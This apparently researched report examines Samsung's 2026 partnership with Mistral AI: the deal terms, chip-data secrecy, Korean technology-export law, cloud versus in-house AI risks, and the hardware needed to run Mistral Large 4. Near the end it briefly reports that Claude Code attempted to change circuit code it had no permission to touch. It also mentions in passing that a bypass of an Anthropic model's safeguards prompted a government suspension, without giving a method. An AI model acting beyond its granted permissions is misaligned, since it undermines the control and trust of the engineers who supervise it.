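# Samsung's 2026 agreement with Mistral to use AI in its chip business

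## What did Samsung and Mistral agree in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and the French AI developer Mistral AI announced a partnership to build AI models for Samsung's semiconductor business. Samsung plans to adapt Mistral's technology to its own engineering and factory data and run the resulting models on its own computers. It also led a €3 billion funding round for Mistral. The companies have not published the contract or reported any results.

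### The two companies

Samsung Electronics makes phones, televisions and home appliances as well as chips. Its sustainability report, *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026), says it employs 259,149 people in 76 countries, and the English edition gives record sales of 333.6 trillion won for 2025 (Samsung, 2026). The agreement with Mistral concerns Samsung's semiconductor business, the Device Solutions (DS) Division. *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'* (정, 2026) reports that chips brought in 99.1% of the company's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, with strong growth in sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors. The division's revenue from January to September was 356.3 trillion won, or 71.2% of the company's total, according to the quarterly filing cited in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). Memory accounted for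 336.3 trillion won of the division's revenue, or about 94%.

Mistral is far smaller and younger than Samsung. Arthur Mensch, now its chief executive, started it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, all researchers from Google DeepMind or Meta. Mensch and Lample are graduates of École Polytechnique (École Polytechnique, 2025). In its funding announcement, Mistral (2026) said it had more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on chips. Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, reported that Mistral's finance chief expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of the year, and that investors valued the American developer Anthropic at nearly 40 times as much as Mistral. Mistral offers customers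 control over their data, the model, the computers and the finished system, and markets this as "sovereign AI", rather than competing mainly on having the strongest model.

### The terms

Mistral's main product is the large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can answer questions, write code and operate software. In training, the network learns a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under a licence.

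An on-premises model runs on computers the customer controls, not on a supplier's cloud. Customers often run open-weight models this way, but they can also run them on a rented cloud, and a supplier can install a closed model on a customer's machines under contract.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry many copies of a chip. Memory chips store data, and logic chips compute with it. Samsung makes its own products and also runs a foundry business, which makes chips that other companies designed.

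Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If 400 of a wafer's 500 chips work, the yield is 80%. At 85%, the same wafer gives 25 more chips to sell at nearly the same cost. Yield matters more than usual to Samsung now because its memory lines ran at 100% of their available hours in the first nine months of 2026, according to 박's report. Samsung cannot raise output by running those lines longer, so it needs more machines, faster processing or a better yield.

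### From April to September

Press reports in spring 2026 were about memory supply. On 2 April, Mensch and other Mistral executives visited Samsung's Hwaseong campus, south of Seoul, and met Jun Young-hyun, the head of the DS Division. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector*, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that they discussed AI chip supply chains and that Mistral wanted a dependable source of chips while memory was scarce. The next day Mensch spoke with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at a state luncheon in Seoul for the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *삼성, '유럽의 오픈AI'에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* (권, 2026) says the companies' concrete discussions began that month.

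On 22 July, the Financial Times reported that Samsung was negotiating an investment in Mistral, possibly of about €1 billion. Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* relayed the story but could not confirm it, and Mistral declined to comment. Reuters mentioned no plan to use Mistral's models in chipmaking. On the afternoon of 8 September, hours before the signing, 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상* still described Samsung's DS Division as only reportedly considering such a use.

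Accounts differ on whether Samsung had invested in Mistral before. Landauro and Howcroft called it a first-time investor, but 장 reported that Samsung's venture-capital affiliate joined a funding round in 2024. A June 2024 headline in The Asia Business Daily, *'European OpenAI' Raises 900 Billion Won... Samsung and Nvidia Also Invest*, fits 장's account. Both accounts can be right, since the affiliate and Samsung Electronics are separate companies.

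Samsung and Mistral signed the agreement at the Élysée Palace in Paris on 8 September, after a summit between Macron and the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung. *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral* (Han, 2026) includes a photograph of Lee Jong-myung, a Samsung executive vice president, exchanging the documents with Mensch in front of both presidents and Samsung's chairman. Sources give different dates because of the time difference. Samsung released its announcement at 1 a.m. on 9 September in Korea, which was early evening on 8 September in Paris. Samsung's website therefore gives the later date, while the copy distributed through Business Wire (Samsung, 2026) gives the earlier one.

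It is unclear exactly what the two men signed. *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit* (Choi, 2026) calls it an investment agreement, but places the signing at a ceremony for memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions without binding anyone. An investment in shares needs a binding contract at some point. The technical cooperation may rest on a binding contract or only on a statement of intent, and neither company has said which. 장 found no statement from Samsung or either government on whether the diplomacy produced the deal or only provided an occasion to sign it.

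### Samsung's statement, clause by clause

In its English statement, Samsung (2026) makes one commitment in the plain future tense, that it "will integrate Mistral's AI services and solutions" across its semiconductor operations. Mistral sells models, the computing infrastructure to run them and software built on them, and "services and solutions" could cover any of these or the time of Mistral's engineers. The only item Samsung names is Mistral Large, Mistral's flagship language model.

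The integration is meant "to develop customized on-premises AI models". The plural suggests several models for different jobs rather than one for the whole division. "Customized" could mean anything from giving an unchanged model relevant documents with each question to training it further on Samsung's own data, which changes its weights. Samsung does not say how far it intends to customize the models.

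The data clause is the most definite in the document. Samsung says the arrangement will let it process sensitive technology and operational data "entirely within the boundaries of Samsung's semiconductor infrastructure". The clause specifies where the data will be, but not who will work with it there. Mistral's staff might well have to work inside those boundaries to adapt the model, because they know it better than Samsung does.

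The two uses are defect detection, which means finding flaws on wafers, typically from inspection images and measurements, and equipment optimisation, which means getting the machines' settings and upkeep right. Samsung "aims" to use these to get faster development, more precise manufacturing and "yield stabilization" in its advanced memory and logic chips. Stabilizing yield is a sensible aim because a new manufacturing process usually starts with a low and erratic yield that engineers then have to raise and hold steady, though Samsung gives no number for it.

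Both of these uses are in the factory. Samsung also expects Mistral's tools to change how it designs chips, but it gives no example of a design task. The Korea Herald's *Partnership follows Samsung's lead investment in French startup's record 3 billion euro* lists chip design first among the partnership's areas, followed by process optimisation and engineering workflows, also without examples. Samsung calls the models for the two factory uses "targeted AI models" and does not say that they will be language models. They may have little to do with Mistral Large, because inspection images and sensor readings are not text.

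The rest of the statement contains little that can be checked. Jun says continuous innovation is needed. Mensch offers Samsung his company's expertise in electronics and semiconductors, presumably a reference to its work with ASML. The statement also links the investment to long-term technical collaboration and describes the partnership as part of a "broader AI transformation" of the chip business. That transformation extends beyond Mistral. *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대* (박, 2026) reports that the chairman has asked for AI in every activity from research to marketing this year, and that the DS Division recently hired one specialist in deep learning and computer vision and another in data engineering.

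### What the Korean accounts add

Korean newspapers gave a fuller version of the plan, and it differs from the English one in several places.

| | Samsung's English statement | Korean accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops the models | Samsung, by integrating Mistral's services | Samsung and Mistral jointly |
| What they build | Customised on-premises models | Models, a platform and a system for operating them |
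| Uses | Defect detection, equipment optimisation | Data analysis, defect prediction, process optimisation |
| Pace | Not stated | In stages, without dates |
| Reach | Memory and logic chips; foundry only in a closing line on customers' needs | The whole DS Division, later a link to customers and partners |

At least four of the Korean reports are timestamped 1 a.m. on 9 September and share much of the same wording, so they almost certainly reproduce one Korean-language release from Samsung. They show what Samsung told its home audience but don't independently confirm its claims.

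The most important difference is joint development. In the English version, Mistral could be an ordinary supplier whose product Samsung builds into its systems. In the Korean version, which Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026) gives in English, the two companies combine Samsung's manufacturing data with Mistral's methods to make something together. Financial News also mentions "joint business initiatives" as a purpose of the investment. A co-developer learns more about its partner's work than a supplier does, and it may have a claim on the result. Choi reported that the model would be exclusive to Samsung, which limits such a claim but leaves its extent unclear. Mistral might be barred from selling that model and still be free to build a similar one for another chipmaker.

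The change from defect detection to defect prediction may only be a result of translation. If it is deliberate, the Korean plan is more ambitious. Instead of finding flaws that already exist, prediction uses machine and process data to estimate that a flaw is likely, perhaps before the wafer has gone through the remaining steps. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, so an early warning lets engineers correct a machine before it spoils more wafers.

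The "operational systems" in Han's English text are the arrangements for running the models from day to day, not an operating system such as Windows. This is what the Korean phrase means in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 미스트랄 AI와 반도체 특화 AI 개발…설계·제조 혁신*. The arrangements would have to cover who may use a model, which data it may access, and how engineers test and replace it. For a company with several businesses and strict secrecy rules, this could take as much work as the models themselves.

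The last stage of the Korean plan is the vaguest. Samsung wants to extend the cooperation across memory, foundry and logic, then build an "AI-based semiconductor ecosystem" that can eventually connect customers and partners. A foundry customer might, for example, use a Samsung model to predict how its design will fare in Samsung's process. This would be hard to reconcile with the promise to keep everything in-house. Foundry customers entrust Samsung with their designs, and some of them compete with one another or with Samsung's own products. Samsung would have to keep each customer's data separate, and it has not said whether customers' designs may be used in training.

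### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company has disclosed a price for the technology, and Samsung has not disclosed the size of its stake, as MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) noted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Samsung pays Mistral a normal fee or whether the investment covers some of the work. The agreement's duration is described only as "long-term". It has no timetable beyond "in stages", so a first pilot could come in a month or in two years.

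Samsung has published no targets for yield, development time or anything else. This is the least surprising of the omissions, since yield figures are among chipmakers' most closely guarded data. As a result, the public might not be able to tell whether Samsung achieves a large improvement or none.

Mistral has released several models under the name "Mistral Large", which differ in size and ability. Samsung has not said which one it will start from, or whether it will move to newer ones as they appear. It has also not said what hardware will run the models. NVIDIA (2025) announced in October 2025 that it and Samsung were building an "AI factory" with 50,000 of NVIDIA's graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, for uses that include chip manufacturing. Those machines are an obvious candidate for running Mistral's models, but neither Samsung nor Mistral has said they will be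 used for this.

Who owns the adapted weights may matter more than any of this. If Samsung trains a Mistral model further on its process data, the new weights will contain some of the information in that data, in a form that is hard to inspect and easy to copy. Samsung would presumably insist on keeping them. But they would derive from Mistral's original weights, whose licence could restrict Samsung's use of the new model, for instance by barring Samsung from using it after the partnership ends or offering it to foundry customers.

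The public has also not seen any terms on what Mistral may reuse from the work. Keeping the data on Samsung's machines stops Mistral from copying it into a general model, but Mistral's engineers can still remember which training methods worked on fab data, which tasks proved worthwhile and which failed. That knowledge would be valuable to Mistral's other industrial customers. Joint development contracts normally cover the reuse of such knowledge, and this one probably does too.

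### Since September

No public evidence so far shows that Samsung has used a Mistral model in its chip business. Searches of the Korean press from October to early December 2026 found no report of one in use, either as a pilot or in regular production. 박's summary of Samsung's third-quarter filing, published on 16 November, covers investment in chip plants, research spending, market shares and a large foundry contract with Tesla, but does not mention Mistral.

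We can't conclude much from three months of silence. Samsung set no deadline, a quarterly filing is an unlikely place to announce internal software, and early trials inside a fab could easily stay secret.

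## Why does Samsung want the models on its own machines?

Samsung's stated reason is secrecy. It says running the models in-house preserves "total control over its mission-critical technologies". The Korean accounts tie this to a South Korean law that protects know-how classed as national core technology from transfer abroad. Han wrote that Samsung wants to use its chip data without sending it outside because the data falls into that class. Samsung probably has a second reason, which it has not stated. A supplier or a foreign government can cut off a cloud service at short notice, but can't easily do that to a model on Samsung's own computers.

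### What a rival could learn from the data

A competitor who saw Samsung's circuit designs would learn how the company solved a problem and what it plans to sell next. In the memory business, a layout that makes each chip slightly smaller is worth a lot of money because more chips fit on every wafer.

Process recipes are probably more valuable still. A recipe lists the settings for one manufacturing step, such as gases, temperatures, pressures and times. Engineers find good settings by running trial wafers, often for years. A rival with the recipe could skip many of those trials, but not all, because its machines and other steps would differ.

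Equipment logs contain error codes, processing times and sensor readings. A single entry is nearly worthless to an outsider, but a year of entries from a whole production line would let a competitor estimate how fast the line runs and which machines cause trouble. The competitor could also reconstruct parts of the recipes, because the sensors record the conditions that the recipes set.

Yield figures reveal what a chip costs to make, though not how to make it. A customer who knew the yield of a new HBM product could bargain harder over its price, and a rival could judge how soon Samsung will ship it in volume. Foundry customers' files contain details of those companies' unreleased products. A leak of these files would hurt the customer first, then Samsung, when that customer took its next chip to another foundry.

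박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다*, reported in June that Samsung already shares some process data in real time with more than 60 suppliers, mainly equipment makers, through a platform called DSEP. Security worries had previously restricted the use of this data. Samsung now accepts some exposure of its data in return for better defect detection and steadier yield, the same benefits it expects from Mistral.

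### The 2023 leak and the rules that followed

Kim (2023) reported in *Samsung Electronics to adopt own AI amid ChatGPT security concerns* that in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, Samsung discovered that people in its chip division had put internal email and source code into the chatbot. The text went to OpenAI's servers, where Samsung could not control who kept it or for how long. Kim does not report that a competitor obtained the material.

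The chip division went on allowing ChatGPT but limited how many characters an employee could enter. This stops someone from pasting in a whole program but does little to protect a short secret such as a yield figure. The consumer division, which makes phones and appliances, banned generative AI on company computers. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, dated the notice of the ban to late April, and Fortune (2023) reported that staff who broke the security policy would face disciplinary action. Later accounts, including Song (2026), in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'*, describe these measures as a blanket ban.

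Both divisions also planned substitutes. Kyung Kye-hyun, then head of the chip division, told staff that Samsung was working with specialised Korean companies on a customised model, which the division rated above OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The division planned to launch a basic service in December 2023 and, two months later, a search service that drew on company knowledge of processes, design and manufacturing. It also planned to use the model to summarise manufacturing data and to write and review code.

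Samsung then developed its own assistant, Gauss. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that Gauss will stay in use because it connects to the company's internal systems. Song adds that Samsung and its Korean rival SK hynix have been running internal services built on open-source models. Samsung's decision to readmit outside tools suggests that its internal ones fell short, though the company has not said how.

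After a trial with about 2,500 employees, Samsung's consumer division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff on 12 June 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*). Reports conflict about the chip division's use of outside tools. Nam wrote on 11 June that the division had not set a schedule for them, but Song wrote a day later that it was already using Claude and planned to add ChatGPT that month and Gemini by the end of the year.

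Song was probably right about Claude. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, arrived in May 2026 at System LSI, the part of the chip division that designs logic chips. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming tool Codex for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and listed manufacturing among the uses.

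Samsung's chip engineers had outside AI tools months before the company signed with Mistral. If secrecy is the reason for building in-house models as well, those models must be for data that Samsung will not give to the outside tools. Samsung has not published which data that is. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak No-jeong, has been somewhat more specific, saying that his company would first use external AI in areas unrelated to national core technologies.

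### The law on national core technologies

The law is the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. It aims to stop vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or corporations without the government's knowledge, according to the introduction to a 2023 English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The strictest controls apply to national core technologies, which the government designates because a leak abroad could harm national security and the economy. Before a revision in July 2024, the list held 75 technologies in 13 fields, according to the legal publisher Asialaw.

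Many of the chip division's advanced design and process technologies are on the list, as 박 noted in September's report on the Mistral investment. Samsung therefore can't readily give an outside AI service its design information, process conditions or yields. The list names technologies, such as the design and manufacture of advanced memory, and companies must work out which of their files would reveal one. A recipe for a current memory chip surely would, but a week of error codes from one machine might not.

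Selling or licensing a technology to a foreign company is clearly a transfer abroad. The holder needs government approval if public money helped fund the research, and otherwise has to report the transfer in advance. Less obvious cases cause more trouble. In June 2023 the industry ministry proposed widening the definitions of export and divulgence, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms* describes manufacturers and their suppliers asking lawyers whether the rules apply to them.

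The National Assembly raised the penalties for leaking national core technology in amendments passed in December 2024. Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025) gives the new maximum fine as 6.5 billion won, up from 1.5 billion. The amendments also extended criminal liability from people who intend a leak to people who know that one will result. According to Chambers, they also let the authorities make a company find out whether it holds national core technology and require holders to register. Chambers also reported that a separate law sets even stricter penalties for technologies that the government classes as strategic.

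The fine of 6.5 billion won is trivial for Samsung, equal to about seven minutes of sales at the chip division's average revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The criminal liability of individual employees is a stronger deterrent, as is the prospect of explaining to the government how a protected process ended up abroad.

How the law applies to foreign cloud services is open to interpretation. If Samsung sent a recipe to a server in Virginia, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the technology had left the country. A server in Seoul run by an American company is a harder case, because the data stays in Korea but a foreign corporation holds it. Samsung would have to argue that holding encrypted data is different from receiving the technology. Chipmakers appear to prefer not to test the law. An unnamed industry official told Song that companies handling national core technologies are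 highly sensitive to any possible transmission to external servers.

Running the models in-house keeps Samsung's data off outside servers, but Mistral's staff might still see it. If Mistral's engineers read process data at Hwaseong to adapt a model, Samsung may be sharing protected technology with a foreign company, even inside its own building. If Mistral took a copy of the adapted weights to Paris to fix a fault, that might also count as an export. Samsung could have Mistral's staff work on invented data, limit them to the software, or clear the arrangement with the government first. Samsung mentions none of these measures in its statement. The 2023 plan, which relied on Korean companies, would have largely avoided the problem.

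### Keeping access to the model

On 12 June 2026, the day Samsung's consumer division opened Claude to its staff, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the main first-hand account. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

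The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so outsiders depend on descriptions of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Legally, this was a licence requirement and not an outright ban, though the effect was the same for a customer without a licensed supplier. By the end of June, the department had authorised release to certain trusted partners.

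The Commerce Department terminated the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The interruption lasted just under three weeks.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Enters the 'Semiconductor Security War'... Samsung, SK hynix Deploy Mythos* reported in early June that Samsung and SK hynix had begun using Mythos to look for security threats. Unless Samsung was among the trusted partners, it lost this tool for protecting its chip secrets within days of starting to use it.

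Mistral has taken advantage of the episode. Its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that politics had affected access to AI in the past and that customers should make sure they keep their access. He didn't name Anthropic. But the June order can't have brought Samsung to Mistral, because the companies began concrete talks in April. At most, it strengthened a case that Samsung was already considering.

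Samsung has a stronger reason to run models on its own machines for factory systems than for office work. A programmer who loses access to one model can switch to another the same day, and in June most of Anthropic's models were still running. But a fab that has built a model into its defect checks would have to test any replacement before using it in production. If Samsung had the weights on its own machines, it could keep using the old model for as long as its licence allowed. It would still depend on Mistral for new versions, and on American suppliers such as NVIDIA if it used their processors to run the model.

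Relying on a supplier can also become expensive, even if Samsung never loses access. *Samsung weighs in-house AI as foreign software fees surge* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that Samsung was considering replacing a core yield-analysis tool in its chip division. If Samsung can build a replacement, it can at least bargain over the fee. It is unclear whether Mistral's technology has any part in that plan.

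### One query, two routes

Suppose an engineer notices that defects on one layer of a chip increased after maintenance on a machine. The engineer asks an AI system why and attaches the machine's log. The system searches the company's files for similar cases and adds what it finds to the question, a technique called retrieval. A server runs the model on the combined text, sends back an answer and usually keeps a record. The table shows how an ordinary cloud service and a system on Samsung's premises would each handle this query.

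| Step | Where a cloud service could leak | Where an in-house system could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer writes the question | Wrong file attached, or a private account used | Wrong file attached, but it stays inside Samsung |
| The system retrieves documents | More material goes to the supplier than the engineer typed | The engineer sees documents meant for another team |
| The text travels to the server | Interception, or a wrongly configured connection | An intruder already inside Samsung's network |
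| The model computes an answer | The supplier's machines handle readable text | Samsung's administrators, or a supplier's staff on site |
| The system keeps a record | Supplier's staff, hackers or a court order reach the stored text | Samsung's own store of queries becomes a target |
| Someone reuses the record | The supplier trains a general model on it, if the contract allows | Samsung trains its model on it, and other users draw out the contents |

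Samsung's security claim is strongest in the middle of the table. Encryption protects text on its way to a cloud server and on the disk afterwards, but an ordinary AI service has to decrypt the text to compute an answer, so the customer relies on the supplier at least for that moment. The supplier can also store the text for much longer. Anthropic, for instance, required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. That may be a sensible safety measure, but it would also leave a process recipe on another company's servers.

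Running the models in-house would also have made the 2023 mistake far less serious, because the employees who put source code into ChatGPT would have put it into a Samsung computer instead. Training and character limits only make such mistakes less common, whereas an in-house system limits the damage when someone makes one. But the system protects Samsung's code only if engineers use it, and if its model is much worse than Claude or ChatGPT, some of them will use those instead.

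### What in-house operation does not solve

Running the models on Samsung's own machines doesn't stop employees from stealing technology, and could make it easier. Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, recalls a series of cases in which former Samsung and SK hynix employees moved to Chinese chipmakers and leaked technology. Today a thief has to know which folder holds a recipe and have permission to open it. A model trained on the whole division's documents could piece the recipe together in response to a plain question. Samsung can log every query and look for odd patterns, but this only helps if someone acts on them before the employee leaves.

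The adapted weights, along with any process data they retain, are a new target for theft. They would fit on a few portable drives. A thief would need suitable computers to run the model, but any large chipmaker has those.

Suppliers' staff, including any Mistral engineers on site, pose a milder version of the same risk because they later work for other customers. Samsung already deals with this problem, since equipment makers' technicians work in every large fab. Samsung's *Semiconductor Technology Security* describes annual audits and security management that extends to partner companies. Samsung can supervise visitors, restrict what their accounts can open and forbid removable storage, but it can't stop them from remembering what they saw.

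Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them in response to certain prompts, especially passages that appeared many times. Factory documents repeat a lot of text because engineers copy the same recipe from report to report. Removing duplicates before training and checking answers for known secrets both reduce the problem. Neither prevents every leak, since a filter that looks for exact wording can miss a paraphrase.

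This is most awkward in the foundry business. Suppose two competing phone companies both have chips made at Samsung, and Samsung trains one model on the problems it solved for each. An engineer working on the second company's chip asks how to fix a timing fault, and the model suggests a solution it learned from the first company's design. One customer's secret has then reached a competitor's product without anyone breaking in or taking a file, and the engineer might not even realise it.

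Retrieval is safer here because the system can check permissions before it fetches a document, so an engineer without access to a customer's files never receives them. The system can't do the same for a fact learned in training, which is spread across billions of weights. Samsung could train a separate copy for each customer, or keep customers' files out of training and use them only through retrieval. The second option is cheaper and easier to explain to a customer's lawyers, but the shared model would learn less.

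### The case for a private cloud

Many companies with valuable secrets use cloud AI, and Samsung is now one of them. A business contract can forbid the supplier from training on the customer's data, limit how long it keeps records and give the customer a right to audit. The supplier can set aside machines for one customer, connect them by a private line and let the customer hold the encryption keys. Some newer processors can keep data encrypted in memory while they compute, so the machine's operator can't read it. Together, these measures make the differences between the two columns of the table much smaller. OpenAI says that data protection, access management and security controls let Samsung's staff use ChatGPT within company policy.

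Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, made a similar argument to Song in June. Choi said the risk depends on how a company operates the service, and that companies can reduce it with encryption, access control and private environments, or by starting with work that involves no secrets. They accept the remaining risk because they expect the benefits to outweigh it.

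Jeong (2026) reported in *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap* that Samsung's System LSI used Claude Code to finish a chip-verification task in two days, after expecting it to take more than a month. TechSpot lists among the tool's mistakes an attempt to change circuit code it had no permission to touch, which means the tool was working close to the design itself. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so the model was almost certainly running on servers outside Samsung. Samsung has therefore already decided that an outside service's safeguards are good enough for at least some chip-design work.

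This weakens the claim that all chip work has to stay in-house, though the claim still holds for a narrower set of data. A contract lets Samsung sue after a leak, but a competitor that learned a recipe would still know it. The law on national core technologies also gives Samsung reason to avoid anything that could arguably count as a transfer, and contracts with foundry customers may forbid it from sharing their files with anyone else. Keeping the model in-house is a reasonable choice for recipes, yields and those files, even though Samsung has to buy and run the hardware and may get a weaker model than the best closed ones. A well-configured cloud service is probably enough for drafting documents, or for checking code that contains no protected technology.

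## What is Mistral Large, and what does it take to run it in-house?

Mistral Large is a series of language models. Large 3 was the newest release when Samsung and Mistral signed their agreement in September 2026. Mistral has since released Large 4, which has about 55% more weights and needs correspondingly more memory. Large 3 fits on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, a common type in AI data centres. The standard version of Large 4 needs two such servers or one newer machine.

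### Large 3 and Large 4

Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s and that it has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for any one token. Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process a token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

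Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, two days late. Mistral lists 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Some accounts give 52 billion active parameters because they include the layers that convert between text and the model's internal numbers, according to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026). The model reads text and images, writes text, and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

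The main training run took two months on about 4,000 NVIDIA processors in Mistral's European data centres and drew about 10 megawatts, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. Between the preview and the release, Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting feedback on its attempts.

Samsung named Mistral Large in its announcement without a version number. Mistral must already have been training Large 4 at the time, given how long the training took. Samsung may therefore have meant Large 4, or it may have planned to start with Large 3 and switch later. Mistral's target uses for Large 4 include chip design and technical drawings, according to Franzen.

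### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Large 4 uses less than 5% of its weights on any one token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them.

1. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with a step called attention, which lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The token for "increased" might pick up that the question is about defects.
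3. A small network in the layer, the router, scores that layer's experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores.
4. Only the selected experts process the token. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.
5. The next layer does the same with its own router and experts. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. It feeds that token back in to get the one after it, until the answer is complete.

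The expert part of a layer computes y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. The sum covers only the selected experts, and the processor skips the rest. Each active weight takes roughly two arithmetic operations, so Large 4 needs about 100 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used all its weights would need about 2 trillion.

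This design reduces computation but not the memory required. The router chooses experts only when a token reaches its layer, and the next token may need different ones. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) states that, in practice, running such a model locally means keeping all its weights in the processors' memory.

Samsung also can't keep a few "chip experts" and delete the rest, because training rarely divides the work among experts by subjects that a person would recognise. Developers can remove experts that a model seldom uses, but this changes the model, so they have to test it again.

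Fetching experts from the server's ordinary memory when needed would be slow. A fast link between that memory and a processor carries about 64 GB a second. Eight such links together would take about a tenth of a second to fetch 49 GB, which limits the model to around ten tokens a second for one user. Hobbyists accept that speed to run a large model at home, but it would be too slow for a fab with hundreds of engineers waiting for answers.

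### How much memory Large 4 needs

Each weight is a number stored in the processor's memory, and the model's size depends on how many bits each weight takes. A trillion weights take 1,000 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 500 GB at 4 bits.

The real files are somewhat larger. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1,060 GB for the standard 8-bit release and 610 GB for Mistral's 4-bit release. The 4-bit release is well over 500 GB because the model has slightly more than a trillion weights and Mistral compressed only the experts to 4 bits, leaving the other layers at 8. The 4-bit format also stores numbers that set the scale for each small group of weights.

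A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory (141 GB each), which is 68 GB more than the 8-bit weights need. But the server can't use all of its memory for the model. The example settings on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, use 85% of each processor's memory, according to CodeReport Global. On eight H200s, that comes to 959 GB, less than the weights alone need.

The table shows how much memory is left on three types of eight-processor server after subtracting the size of the weights. The size for Large 3 assumes one byte per weight, and the other sizes come from Digital Matters.

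| Server | Total memory | Left after Large 3, 8-bit | Left after Large 4, 8-bit | Left after Large 4, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200 | 1,128 GB | 453 GB | 68 GB | 518 GB |
| Eight B200 | 1,440 GB | 765 GB | 380 GB | 830 GB |
| Eight B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,425 GB | 1,040 GB | 1,490 GB |

These figures fit the developers' advice. Mistral says that Large 3 runs at 8 bits on a single H200 or B200 server. Digital Matters reports that running Large 4 at 8 bits with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, takes two H200 servers or one B300 server. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the 4-bit release can run on four B200 or B300 processors.

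The leftover memory has to hold the key-value cache for every conversation in progress. The cache stores intermediate results for each token the model has processed, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. It grows with the length of the input and the number of users.

Published designs need from tens to several hundred kilobytes of cache per token. The estimates here assume 100 kilobytes for Large 4. The Hugging Face example allows 16 simultaneous requests of up to 131,072 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens in total. At full length, these requests would need 210 GB of cache. A single input of a million tokens would need about 100 GB, which is more than eight H200s have left after loading the 8-bit weights.

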